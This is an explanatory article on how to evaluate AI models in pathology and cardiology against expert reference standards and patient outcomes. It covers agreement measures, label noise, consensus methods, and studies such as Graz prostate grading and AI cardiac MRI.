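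Grades can be useful despite this variation. In the study that measured agreement on the percentage of pattern 4, higher Grade Groups were associated with more recurrences regardless of which pathologist assigned them.

### Breast biopsies chosen to be difficult

When pathologists grade the same slides, how much they agree depends on which slides the researchers choose. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) asked 115 American pathologists to each diagnose 60 of 240 breast biopsies. Three internationally recognised specialists had already examined every case independently, then met to settle their differences. The participants matched the specialists' consensus in 75.3% of their 6,900 diagnoses.

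| Consensus diagnosis | Share of the 240 cases | Participants who agreed | Specialists' own first diagnoses that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 30% | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells short of cancer) | 30% | 48% | 80% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells confined to the ducts) | 30% | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 10% | 96% | 97% |

Pathologists rarely missed invasive cancer. They disagreed mainly about atypia, which lies between benign tissue and carcinoma in situ. The researchers included many more cases of atypia and carcinoma in situ than a pathologist would normally see, so that they could measure agreement on these diagnoses precisely. The 75.3% agreement rate is therefore not an estimate of how often an ordinary biopsy report is right.

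A later analysis estimated that a consensus panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses for the mix of breast biopsies seen in normal practice, according to The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*.

However, the same analysis makes a diagnosis of atypia look less reliable. Of the women whose pathologist diagnosed atypia, the panel would give 53.6% a less serious diagnosis and 8.6% a more serious one, and would confirm only about 38%. With the panel's diagnosis as the standard, the earlier 48% resembles a sensitivity and the 38% resembles a positive predictive value, which is low because atypia is much rarer than benign tissue.

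Both figures may be worse than they would be in a hospital, since participants saw one slide per case and could not order further tests or ask a colleague.

### Random and disputed cores in ProMort

The Swedish ProMort study shows that case selection affects a model's agreement scores as well as those of pathologists. Ji, Zelic and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology*, tested a neural network called GleasonAI on 10,366 biopsy cores collected from 1,028 patients between 1998 and 2015. One pathologist's grades were the reference standard for all the cores, and the model's quadratic weighted kappa with those grades was 0.86. When the researchers included only the cores that the pathologist had called malignant, kappa fell to 0.71 in one cohort and 0.68 in the other.

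Quadratic weighted kappa compares the actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, which is larger when the cases are more varied. The fall in kappa therefore does not mean that the model made more mistakes on those cores than the researchers had realised. Suppose two pathologists differ by one grade on half the cores and agree on the rest. Kappa is 0.63 if the cores are spread evenly over Grade Groups 1 to 3, but 0.91 if they are spread evenly from benign to Grade Group 5. About half of ProMort's cores were benign, and including them made the cases more varied.

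Three pathologists graded two smaller sets of cores. The researchers calculated each pathologist's average kappa with the other two, and the model's average kappa with all three.

| | 548 malignant cores chosen for disagreement | 347 cores chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologists | 0.57, 0.64 and 0.67 | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| GleasonAI | 0.62 | 0.90 |

The first set contains only cores that two of the pathologists had given different Gleason scores, so it leaves out the easy ones. The random set probably contains many benign cores, which raise kappa for the reason above. Neither column alone shows how well pathologists agree on prostate cancer.

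Kappa also depends on how disagreements are weighted. For Grade Group, the two pathologists whose disagreements defined the first set had a kappa of 0.53 with quadratic weights but 0.24 with linear weights, because linear weights count small disagreements more heavily.

Ji and colleagues conclude that the model performs on a par with experienced pathologists. The random set supports this fairly well, although the model was at the bottom edge of the range. The disputed set is weaker evidence because the way it was selected favours the model. Its cores were chosen because two pathologists disagreed on them, which lowers both pathologists' averages, whereas the model's disagreements did not affect the selection. A fairer comparison is with the third pathologist, whose disagreements did not affect it either. That pathologist had kappas of 0.75 and 0.61 with the first two, while the model had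 0.67 and 0.51.

Even this comparison may partly reflect shared habits. In both sets, the two pathologists who agreed best with each other worked in Bologna, while the others worked in Turin and Stockholm. Pathologists in the same city may distinguish pattern 3 from pattern 4 in the same way, whether or not they are correct.

ProMort's patients are also unusual, because researchers chose about half of them for having died of prostate cancer. In the study's protocol, *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, Ji, Zelic and colleagues (2025) warn that this limits comparisons with other studies and with ordinary patients. A kappa from ProMort therefore cannot be compared directly with one from, for example, *Pathologist-Level Grading of Prostate Biopsies with Artificial Intelligence* (2019), in which 23 specialists graded 87 biopsies. Each specialist's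 average kappa with the others ranged from 0.60 to 0.73. The model's average kappa with the specialists was 0.62, near the bottom of the specialists' range.

### Eleven consultants, eleven models

Disagreement among experts also affects the models trained on their labels. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) studied this with 11 intensive care consultants at a hospital in Glasgow. Each consultant rated the same 60 patient records from A (stable) to E (severely unstable), using six variables, including heart rate, blood pressure and the dose of adrenaline. The researchers then trained a separate random forest on each consultant's ratings, with the same patients and predictors, so the 11 models differed only in the ratings used to train them.

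The researchers report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.383 for the Glasgow data. When they then ran the models on 2,600 records from an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, Cohen's kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48.

The models reproduced their consultants' rating habits. One consultant had rated 10% of the Glasgow records E and only 3% C, the middle category. Another had rated 2% E and 37% C. In Bern, the first consultant's model rated 11.2% of records E and the second's 1.5%. Both consultants' ratings were consistent enough for a model to learn them well, so carelessness does not explain the difference. A hospital that bought one of these models would probably not know that it reflected one consultant's idea of a very sick patient.

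The consultants themselves would probably have disagreed less than the low kappa in Bern suggests. Sixty records are very few for learning five categories, so even two models trained on the same consultant's ratings of different patients would have given different ratings.

Within the next hour, half of the Bern patients left intensive care alive and half died. The researchers counted A as the right answer for those who left and E for those who died. By this standard the models did badly, and one was right for only 566 of the 2,600 records. But the consultants had rated how ill patients were, not whether they would leave or die within an hour, and a patient rated B might reasonably be discharged.

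Agreement among the models was somewhat higher for patients who died (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.267) than for those who were discharged (0.174). In another analysis with simpler models, five hours of readings for each patient and broader categories, the kappa for patients who died was 0.579. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore depended on how the researchers set up the test.

### How errors in the reference limit a comparison

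Label noise means mistakes in the answers used to train or test a model. In training, random mistakes can partly cancel out if there are enough cases, so a model can become more accurate than the people who labelled its data. Consistent mistakes do not cancel out, as the Glasgow models show. In testing, even random mistakes are a problem, because a correct prediction is counted as an error when the reference answer is wrong.

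Suppose a pathologist who sorts tumours into low and high grade is right 85% of the time, and researchers use this pathologist's grades as the reference standard. A model is right 95% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the pathologist's. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.815

The researchers would report 81.5% accuracy for a model that is really right 95% of the time. Other graders would give the following results.

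| Grader tested against this pathologist | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 100% | 85% |
| Model with unrelated errors | 95% | 81.5% |
| Second pathologist with unrelated errors | 85% | 74.5% |
| Model that copies the reference pathologist exactly | 85% | 100% |

When a developer trains a model on one pathologist's labels and tests it against the same pathologist's labels, a model that copies the pathologist gets the best score, even though it is no more accurate than the pathologist. The developer may therefore be measuring how well the model imitates the pathologist.

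In ProMort, GleasonAI graded one blurred core 3 + 4 where the reference pathologist had seen no cancer. Another pathologist confirmed areas of patterns 3 and 4, but the main results count the grade as the model's mistake. On a second core, the reference grade was 4 + 3 and the model found no cancer. The reviewing pathologist judged two of the three marked regions benign and could not settle the third without a further stain.

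If researchers knew the reference pathologist's accuracy, they could reverse the calculation:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − 0.15) / 0.70

For a measured accuracy of 81.5%, the formula correctly gives 95%. But it works only if the model's errors are unrelated to the pathologist's, and they usually are related because some tumours are hard for everyone. Suppose nobody gets the easiest 70% of cases wrong, and the pathologist is right on half of the rest, which again makes 85% overall. A model that is right on 95% of all cases then agrees with the pathologist on 85% of them. From that 85%, the formula would estimate the model's accuracy as 100% instead of 95%.

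### Consensus and adjudication

Researchers usually try to improve the reference by asking more experts. If three pathologists are each right 85% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote between low and high grade is right 94% of the time. The 95% accurate model would score 89.5% against that vote, instead of 81.5%. But if all the errors fall on hard cases that each pathologist gets right only half the time, as in the example above, the vote is also right only half the time on those cases, so it is no better than one pathologist.

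Discussion can correct mistakes that voting would not, because one expert may point out something the others missed. In the breast study, two of the three specialists at first overlooked a small area of invasion in one case but agreed it was there after the panel met. But discussion can also let the most senior or confident person decide. Elmore and colleagues reduced this risk by having the specialists record their diagnoses independently before they met.

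A consensus diagnosis also hides earlier disagreement, because a case that split the panel counts the same as one on which everyone agreed from the start. The breast specialists were unanimous on only 180 of the 240 cases before discussion. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, three pathologists scoring a protein that guides lung cancer treatment all agreed on 62% of 199 cases. Another group of experts might have settled the disputed cases differently. For 17 of the 240 breast biopsies, the specialists initially disagreed and their eventual consensus differed from the participants' most common diagnosis.

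Panel members also have an advantage when researchers compare them with outsiders. If three pathologists are each right 85% of the time and their errors are unrelated, each will match their majority vote on 87% of cases, because each has a vote in it. An equally accurate outsider will match it on only 81%. The breast specialists' first diagnoses matched their final consensus 90.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the participants. Some of that gap probably reflects greater skill, but some of it exists because the specialists set the consensus themselves.

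In adjudication, two experts grade every case and a third grades only those on which they disagree, which takes less work than having all three grade everything. With the same three pathologists, the third would examine about a quarter of the cases, and the final grades would be right 94% of the time, as often as with a full vote. But the third pathologist never sees the cases on which the first two made the same mistake, and may be swayed by their opinions if the researchers reveal them.

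Nagpal and colleagues had at least three pathologists review each of 331 slides from removed prostates. A specialist then read their comments and chose the final grade. The researchers also left out 20 patients for whom the specialist could not give a confident diagnosis. This makes the reference grades more reliable but removes some of the cases where a second opinion would be most useful.

Some researchers ask for another review only where the model and the reference disagree. The ProMort protocol includes such a review for large disagreements. This is a good way to find mistakes in the reference. But if researchers then recalculate the model's score, it can only stay the same or rise, because nobody has looked for cases where the model and the reference are both wrong.

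### Weighting experts with the Dawid-Skene method

A majority vote gives a careful expert and a careless one the same say. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each expert is without knowing any of the right answers. For low and high grades, it works like this:

1. Give each case a starting probability of being high grade, such as the share of experts who called it high.
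2. Treat these probabilities as if they were correct. Use them to estimate how common high-grade cases are, and each expert's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability for each case, giving more weight to the experts who now appear more reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose that after a few rounds, 30% of cases appear to be high grade. Pathologist A has an estimated sensitivity and specificity of 95%, while B and C each have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. On one biopsy, A says high and the other two say low. The two possibilities have these weights:

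high: 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.0257

low: 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.0224

The probability of high grade is 0.0257/(0.0257 + 0.0224), or 53%. This result narrowly favors A's grade over the majority's and shows that the two grades are almost equally likely, which a vote would have hidden.

Step 3 is the weak point because it multiplies the experts' probabilities together as though their errors were unrelated. If B and C had trained together and shared a mistaken habit, they would often agree, and the method could overestimate their accuracy and underestimate A's. The same problem would arise with ProMort's two Bologna pathologists. The basic version also assumes that all high-grade cases are equally hard to recognise, and it needs enough cases graded by the same people to estimate each person's error rates.

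Sylolypavan and colleagues chose among experts differently, keeping only the consultants whose ratings a model could reproduce well, on the theory that these consultants had applied their own rules consistently. In Bern, a model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants had an F1 score (here roughly the share of correct answers) of 0.25, compared with 0.44 for a model trained on the vote of the selected consultants.

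The improvement is large, but consistent ratings may not be accurate, because a consultant can apply a bad rule consistently. Across the 11 consultants, the correlation between how learnable a consultant's ratings were and how well the resulting model performed in Bern was 0.51 in the first test. In the test with five hours of readings and broader categories, the correlation was −0.51, so more learnable ratings tended to produce worse models. Selecting consultants brought only a slight gain in that test.

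### Averaging several experts

When experts give numbers, such as a percentage risk of death, researchers can average them. Suppose each expert's error has variance s², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r. The average of k experts then has an error variance of

s² × (r + (1 − r)/k)

Adding experts shrinks only the second part. Here is the typical error (the square root of the variance) when a single expert's typical error is 20 percentage points.

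| Experts averaged | Unrelated errors (r = 0) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 16.3 | 18.6 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 14.8 | 18.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 14.1 | 17.9 |

If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three estimates achieves most of the possible reduction in variance, and averaging even a thousand would leave an error of about 14 points. Averaging also doesn't remove biases the experts share, such as the Memorial Sloan Kettering clinicians' tendency to overestimate the risk of death.

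Researchers cannot measure r, the correlation between two experts' errors, from agreement studies alone, because they would also need to know the right answers. Kappa would be high whether the experts gave similar answers because both were nearly right or because both made the same mistakes.

Voting helps little if the experts can barely do the task. In *Computational Mapping of Reactive Stroma in Prostate Cancer Yields Interpretable, Prognostic Biomarkers*, Pleasure, Redekop and colleagues (2026) showed four pathologists 100 small images of the tissue around prostate glands and asked whether each looked normal or abnormal. The reference standard was whether the tissue came from close to the cancer or far from it. Kappas between pathologists ranged from 0.01 to 0.28. The best pathologist classified 59% of the images correctly, compared with 55% for a vote of all four and 62% for a vote of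 the three prostate specialists.

The model was right 70% of the time. But the researchers had trained it to distinguish tissue near a cancer from tissue farther away, while the pathologists had to decide what "abnormal" meant, and tissue near a cancer can look normal. The result is stronger evidence that the model detects something pathologists do not routinely look for than that it does their job better.

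### One doctor, a panel or a consensus

Whether a model outperforms doctors can depend on how many doctors it is compared with. A model that is right 90% of the time is more accurate than one pathologist who is right 85% of the time, but less accurate than a majority vote of three such pathologists, which would be right 94% of the time if their errors were unrelated.

If patients normally get one doctor's opinion, it makes sense to compare a model with individual doctors, but the result then depends heavily on which doctor is chosen. Nagpal and colleagues compared their model with 29 pathologists. The model's grades matched the specialist reference on 70% of slides, while the pathologists' grades matched it on 61% on average, with individuals ranging from 31% to 74%. Of the ten pathologists who graded every slide, two did better than the model. The researchers did not report how the model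 would have compared with the 29 pathologists' combined opinion, which might have been more accurate than most of the individual pathologists.

How a model compares with doctors also depends on the doctors' experience. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Significantly Improves Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies by Pathologists* (2020) tested 14 people, including three trainees, against a reference standard set by three specialists who each had more than 20 years' experience. A model could beat the average of the 14 without beating the three specialists.

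No model can beat an expert consensus that is also the reference standard. The panel of three pathologists described above is wrong about one case in 16, but it would score 100% against its own vote. A perfect model would score 94%, and the 90% accurate model would score 85%.

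## Comparisons settled by what happened to the patients

Researchers can avoid the limits of an expert reference standard by judging both doctors and models against what happened to the patients. For example, pathologists and a model grade the same slides, and the researchers check whose grades better separate the patients who later died from those who didn't. The researchers don't have to decide who was right when the experts disagree, and the model can score higher than all of them.

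### How deaths can decide between two readers

Suppose two readers sort the same 1,000 tumours into low and high grade and disagree about 200. Reader A alone calls 100 of these high, and reader B alone calls the other 100 high. Ten years later, 15 patients in the first group and five in the second have died of the cancer. Reader A's grades predicted these patients' outcomes better, even if most pathologists would have agreed with B. The 800 tumours on which the readers agreed don't show which of them is the better predictor.

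This comparison does not show which individual grades were correct. Of the 100 patients whom only reader A graded high, 85 survived, but the high grade was not necessarily wrong for any of them. The method therefore works only for large groups with long follow-up and enough deaths.

It also compares descriptions of the tumour rather than full forecasts. Doctors combine a pathologist's grade with the cancer's stage, the patient's age and other facts to make a prognosis. The winner has produced the more useful input, but might not make the better forecast.

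Few studies of AI grading have used this design. *Artificial intelligence in prostate biopsy* (Alwahaibi, 2026) lists eight key studies with their main results. All the results are measures such as accuracy or agreement, and none measures later recurrence or death.

### The Graz prostate study

The best-known exception is *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading* (Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues, 2021), a study by Google Health and the Medical University of Graz in Austria. It used stored slides from 2,807 men who had their prostates removed between 1995 and 2014. Half of the men had at least 13 years of follow-up. Pathologists at Graz began recording Gleason scores routinely in 2000, so the comparison between the model and the pathologists covers 1,517 men, 53 of whom died of prostate cancer.

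The AI's risk score took three steps:

1. A neural network classified small squares of each slide as free of tumour or as Gleason pattern 3, 4 or 5. It had learned to do this from 112 million squares that pathologists had labelled, all from patients at other institutions.
2. Software counted the squares on all of a patient's slides, typically about 30, and calculated what percentage of the tumour belonged to each pattern.
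3. A Cox model turned the percentages of patterns 4 and 5 into a risk score. It did not need pattern 3, because the three percentages add up to 100.

An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Prostate Cancer-Specific Mortality with A.I.-based Gleason Grading* (Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues, 2020), gives the weights. Among the 1,517 men, each additional 10 percentage points of pattern 4 multiplied the hazard of dying from prostate cancer by 1.58, and each additional 10 points of pattern 5 multiplied it by 1.63. A man whose tumour was 40% pattern 4 and 10% pattern 5 would have about ten times the hazard of a man whose tumour was entirely pattern 3.

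Grade Groups leave out some of the information in the percentages. A tumour with 55% pattern 4 and one with 85% both belong to Grade Group 3 if the rest is pattern 3, but the Cox model gives the second almost four times the hazard of the first.

The researchers fitted the Cox model to the Graz patients themselves, using leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each man's score comes from a model fitted to all the others. These are the results for the 1,517 men:

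| Reading | C-index (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Grade Groups from the original pathology reports | 0.79 (0.71 to 0.86) |
| AI risk score | 0.87 (0.81 to 0.91) |
| AI risk score cut into five groups | 0.85 (0.79 to 0.90) |
| Average of the AI group and the pathologists' Grade Group | 0.86 (0.80 to 0.91) |

The AI score put about eight more of every 100 comparable pairs of men in the right order than the pathologists' grades did (confidence interval 1 to 15). Wulczyn and colleagues chose this comparison before running the test, so they could not have picked it because it favoured the AI.

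### Where the AI and the pathologists disagreed

The researchers divided the AI's scores into five groups of the same sizes as the pathologists' Grade Groups, to compare the two readings group by group. The table shows the estimated share of men in each group who had not died of prostate cancer after ten years, with the number of men in brackets.

| Pathologists' Grade Group | AI group lower | AI group the same | AI group higher |
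|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 100% (327) | 99% (281) |
| 2 | 100% (212) | 98% (179) | 93% (82) |
| 3 | 100% (117) | 98% (56) | 97% (51) |
| 4 | 100% (83) | 81% (26) | 72% (18) |
| 5 | 93% (53) | 65% (32) | – |

The AI and the pathologists put only 620 of the 1,517 men (41%) in the same group, which gives an unweighted kappa of about 0.17. In many of the disagreements, the men's outcomes fit the AI's grouping better than the pathologists'. A study that measured only agreement would have made the AI look poor, which would be somewhat unfair because the researchers designed the AI groups to rank risk, not to reproduce Grade Groups.

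Pathologists had placed 436 men in Grade Groups 3 to 5. The AI put 181 of them in its two lowest groups, and none of the 181 died of prostate cancer. At the average rate for their Grade Groups, at least six or so would have died of it within ten years, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Their true risk may still be above zero, since the 95% confidence interval extends to about 2%.

The AI did less well among low-grade tumours. It moved 281 of the 608 men in Grade Group 1 to a higher group, yet 99% of them had not died of prostate cancer ten years later. Because the group sizes had to match, the AI could move some men down only by moving others up. The hazard was no higher in its second group than in its first (a ratio of 0.71, with a confidence interval of 0.17 to 2.97), whereas the pathologists' Grade Group 2 had 3.85 times the hazard of Grade Group 1. In the full cohort of 2,807 men, which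 had 134 prostate cancer deaths, the AI's second group had 2.83 times the hazard of its first.

### How much of the gap comes from better reading

Part of the AI's 0.08 lead comes from comparing a continuous score with five groups, since two men in the same group count as a tie. Grouping the AI's scores lowered its C-index from 0.87 to 0.85.

Another part could come from the Cox model, which the researchers fitted to deaths at Graz, while the pathologists had to use fixed rules to convert patterns into grades. Wulczyn and colleagues report two tests of this in the earlier version of the paper. When they fitted the Cox model only to patients from before the comparison period, the grouped score had a C-index of 0.86, so the leave-one-out method had not inflated the result. When they replaced the Cox model with the pathologists' own rules for converting percentages to grades, the AI's C-index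 was 0.84.

That leaves a gap of about 0.05 between the AI's reading and the pathologists'. With only 53 deaths, a gap this size could well be due to chance. Even the grouped score's larger lead of 0.07 had a confidence interval that began at 0.00.

The result also depends on the grades the AI was compared with. These came from routine reports that different pathologists wrote over 15 years while the grading rules were changing, which probably made the grades less consistent. They were not unusually poor, though, as Wulczyn and colleagues cite a large study in which similar staging groups had a C-index of 0.80 for the same outcome.

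A panel of specialists would have been harder to beat. When Nagpal and colleagues tested an earlier Google model, they also compared how well readings by the model, the 29 general pathologists and the reference specialists predicted a rise in PSA after surgery or other signs that the cancer had progressed.

| Reader | C-index from Grade Groups | C-index from pattern percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Google model | 0.65 | 0.697 |
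| General pathologists | 0.63 | 0.674 |
| Specialists | 0.69 | 0.690 |

The specialists' Grade Groups predicted outcomes better than the model's. When the researchers used percentages instead, the model and the specialists were about equal. The general pathologists also did better with percentages, and their improvement was larger than the model's lead over them on either measure. The pathologists' percentages were not available at Graz, so nobody knows how much using them would have narrowed the gap there.

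The gap between the AI score and the pathologists' grades also shrinks when each is combined with the tumour's stage. Wulczyn and colleagues found a C-index of 0.90 for the AI score with stage and 0.87 for the grades with stage. A hospital that already combines grade and stage would therefore gain less from the AI score than the comparison without stage suggests.

Even deaths are an imperfect reference standard, because the researchers took the cause of death from death certificates, which can be wrong. A doctor who knew that a man had a high-grade tumour might have been more likely to attribute his death to the cancer. That bias would favour the pathologists' grades, so it cannot explain why the AI did better.

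### When treatment follows the human reading

A more serious problem is that doctors act on pathologists' grades. If a high grade leads to extra treatment and the treatment works, some patients survive because of the grade, which makes the grade look like a false alarm. The AI's reading didn't affect treatment, because nobody saw it at the time.

An example shows how large the distortion can be. A pathologist and an AI each grade 320 of 1,000 tumours as high. They are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Extra treatment halves the risk of death, and doctors give it to every patient whose tumour the pathologist grades as high.

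| Who graded the tumour high | Patients | Deaths with no extra treatment | Deaths when doctors follow the pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 160 | 66 | 33 |
| Pathologist only | 160 | 24 | 12 |
| AI only | 160 | 24 | 24 |
| Neither | 520 | 36 | 36 |

Without extra treatment, the pathologist and the AI both have an AUC of 0.66. When doctors give extra treatment based on the pathologist's grades, the pathologist's AUC falls to 0.56 and the AI's to 0.62. Twice as many patients then die in the group that only the AI graded high as in the group that only the pathologist graded high. The AI seems clearly better only because treatment based on the pathologist's grades saved 45 lives.

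The distortion can also favour the human reader. If doctors withhold treatment from patients whose scans look hopeless, the reading can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, as van Amsterdam and colleagues describe for models.

At Graz, some of the 181 men whom only the pathologists graded high may have survived because they received radiotherapy or hormones after surgery. This probably doesn't explain most of the result, because the hospital recorded further treatment for only 190 of the 1,517 men. Among the other 1,327, the AI score had a C-index of 0.85 and the pathologists' grades had one of 0.77, a gap of 0.08 (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.17), the same as before.

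Looking only at untreated men does not fully solve the problem. Some may have had treatment at other hospitals, which the Graz records would not show. Doctors may also have left men with high-grade tumours untreated because other signs were good, for example if the surgeon had removed the whole tumour. High grades would then look less dangerous in this group than they are.

The researchers chose surgical patients partly to limit such distortion, because treatment varies less after surgery than after a biopsy. That choice means the Graz study provides little evidence about biopsies, where the grade influences treatment most.

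### Ejection fraction in 27,382 heart patients

A much larger study applied the same design to heart scans. Ejection fraction is the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. If the chamber holds 150 millilitres when full and 60 after contracting, the ejection fraction is 90/150, or 60%. To measure it with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), a clinician or a program traces the chamber's inner wall on a series of images. Cardiologists use the result to decide who needs stronger treatment or an implanted device.

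*AI Cardiac MRI Beats Clinicians at Predicting Mortality* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* of 27,382 patients, nearly all from London and the rest from Pittsburgh. Over a median follow-up of 5.6 years, 3,458 (13%) died. The researchers compared how well the clinicians' and the AI's measurements predicted death from any cause.

| C-index for death | Clinicians' measurement | AI measurement |
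|---|---|---|
| Ejection fraction alone | 0.637 | 0.669 |
| Ejection fraction, age and sex | 0.777 | 0.781 |

The AI's advantage is small, but with so many deaths it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Every doctor knows a patient's age and sex, so the second row better reflects practice. In that row, the AI's measurement put about four more of every 1,000 comparable pairs in the right order. Yesil reasonably concludes that a gain of this size will rarely change how doctors classify a patient's risk.

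In Yesil's article, clinicians measured ejection fraction, and a statistical model forecast deaths from both sets of measurements. The title could wrongly suggest that the clinicians tried to forecast deaths themselves and did worse.

The clinicians' measurements added little once the AI's were in the model. Adding the AI's measurements to the clinicians' improved the model's fit by 168 on a chi-squared scale, while adding the clinicians' to the AI's improved it by only 7.5. Similarly, in Graz, averaging the pathologists' grades with the AI's groups raised the C-index by just 0.01. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, by contrast, doctors' forecasts significantly improved a model's. Those doctors could draw on facts the model lacked, whereas a clinician and an AI tracing the same scan have the same information.

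Treatment may also have distorted this comparison. Cardiologists normally use clinicians' measurements to choose treatment. If they did so here, patients with a low ejection fraction by the clinicians' measurements were more likely to get drugs or devices that kept them alive. This would make those measurements look less accurate, and even a small effect could account for a difference of 0.004.

### Why consistent measurement predicts better

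A program can improve on clinicians' measurements just by making smaller random errors. *Precision measurement of cardiac structure and function in cardiovascular magnetic resonance* describes a test in which patients were scanned twice, so differences between the two results were mostly measurement error. Ejection fraction typically varied by 6.0% of its value when three clinicians measured it and by 4.2% when a program did. The program took 20 seconds per patient, compared with 13 minutes for the clinicians.

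Such errors matter most near a threshold for treatment. Cardiologists commonly consider implanting a defibrillator when ejection fraction is 35% or less. If a patient's true value is 37%, random errors of the sizes above would push the clinicians' measurement below 35% about 18% of the time, and the program's about 10%.

Random error also makes it harder to rank patients, because it spreads out the measurements and increases the overlap between those who die and those who survive. If true ejection fraction follows a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of s, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of e, then

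measured AUC = Φ(Φ⁻¹(true AUC) × s / √(s² + e²))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose s is 12 percentage points and an error-free measurement would have an AUC of 0.670. For an average ejection fraction of 60%, the clinicians' error is 3.6 points and the program's is 2.5. The clinicians' measurements would then have an AUC of 0.663 and the program's 0.667.

A gain of this size is close to the 0.004 that the large heart study found after accounting for age and sex, but far below the gap of 0.033 for ejection fraction alone. Random error could produce the larger gap only if the clinicians' typical error were more than 9 points. Routine measurements at several hospitals probably vary more than those of three clinicians in a test, but an error that large seems unlikely.

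Part of the larger gap may instead reflect age and sex. After the researchers accounted for both, the AI led by 0.004. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the lead would have been about 0.013 if ejection fraction were unrelated to age and sex. The AI's measurements may therefore have been more closely related to age and sex than the clinicians' were.

Other evidence suggests that automated measurements can be more accurate than manual ones. *Validation of Artificial Intelligence Cardiac MRI Measurements* compared MRI results with readings from catheters inside the heart. For the amount of blood pumped per beat, the correlation with the catheter readings was 0.74 for the AI's measurements and 0.68 for manual ones. Like a death, a catheter reading doesn't depend on an expert's opinion of the scan, and unlike a death, it can't be affected by later treatment.

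Better measurement can improve prediction without any AI. *Effectiveness of late gadolinium enhancement to improve outcomes prediction in patients* includes 444 patients who had both MRI and ultrasound scans of the heart, usually within days of each other. Ejection fraction from MRI predicted death better than the value clinicians estimated by eye from the ultrasound.

Consistency does not guarantee accuracy. If a program overestimated every patient's ejection fraction by four points, its C-index would not change, but some patients who needed a defibrillator would no longer fall below the threshold for one. Consistency can also depend on equipment. When Wulczyn and colleagues scanned slides twice on the same machine, the AI's results were almost identical (an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match). Across four types of scanner, R² was sometimes lower but always above 0.94.

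### Models trained on outcomes instead of grades

The Google models learned to recognise Gleason patterns from pathologists' labels. Developers can instead train a network directly on patients' outcomes, so that it may find features pathologists don't grade. But each patient provides only one outcome to learn from, while a pathologist can label thousands of small areas on a single slide.

Eminaga, Saad and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence unravels interpretable malignancy grades of prostate cancer on histology images*, used this approach to create a grading system with four risk groups. They developed it on tissue from 600 Canadian men who had their prostates removed. The cancer recurred in 225 of them. In a test on 889 men from other Canadian hospitals, the model's C-index for recurrence was 0.682.

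The researchers then tested whether the four groups predicted death from prostate cancer better than the pathologists' grades. They added the groups and the grades separately to a model based on cancer stage, then compared the resulting models using the Akaike information criterion. This measures how poorly a model fits and adds a penalty for complexity, so lower values are better.

| Test cohort | Patients | Stage and AI groups | Stage and pathologists' grades |
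|---|---|---|---|
| CPCBN, Canada | 889 | 167.1 | 169.6 |
| PROCURE, Quebec | 897 | 172.7 | 178.7 |
| PLCO, United States | 861 | 310.9 | 301.2 |

The AI groups fitted better in the two Canadian cohorts, though only slightly in the first. The pathologists' grades fitted better in the American cohort, but the difference was not statistically significant. These results only partly support Eminaga and colleagues' claim that their system is superior to the current Grade Groups.

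They also report that nobody in the AI's low-risk group died of prostate cancer in any of the three cohorts, while some men in Grade Group 1 died of it in two of the cohorts. This comparison is fair only if the two groups are similar in size, because a very small low-risk group could easily have no deaths. The Graz researchers avoided this problem by matching the sizes of their groups.

The new system is also not fully independent of pathologists, because Eminaga and colleagues used Gleason patterns to choose the training samples. They included pattern 3 samples only from men who had no recurrence, so the network could learn that pattern 3 meant a good outcome even if this was not always true. When five pathologists later viewed images from the four groups, they described the low-risk group as mostly pattern 3 and the high-risk group as mostly patterns 4 and 5. The network may have learned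 independently that these patterns matter, but the choice of samples had already steered it towards them.

Doctors' decisions also affected the recorded outcomes. The researchers counted a man as having a recurrence if his PSA rose or never fell far enough after surgery, or if he started further treatment. Doctors are more likely to recommend further treatment for a high-grade tumour, so some of the recurrences partly reflect the pathologist's grade. A network trained on these outcomes learns to predict both doctors' decisions and the behaviour of the cancer.

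Data from randomised trials can reduce this problem. The American company ArteraAI developed its prostate cancer model from biopsy slides, clinical data and long-term outcomes in trials of radiotherapy. Within each trial, treatments were assigned at random, so a man's grade did not determine which one he received. Grade could still affect who could join a trial and what treatment men received if the cancer returned. Because the model also uses clinical data such as PSA, its forecasts could be better than those based on a pathologist's grade even if it were no better than the pathologist at reading slides.

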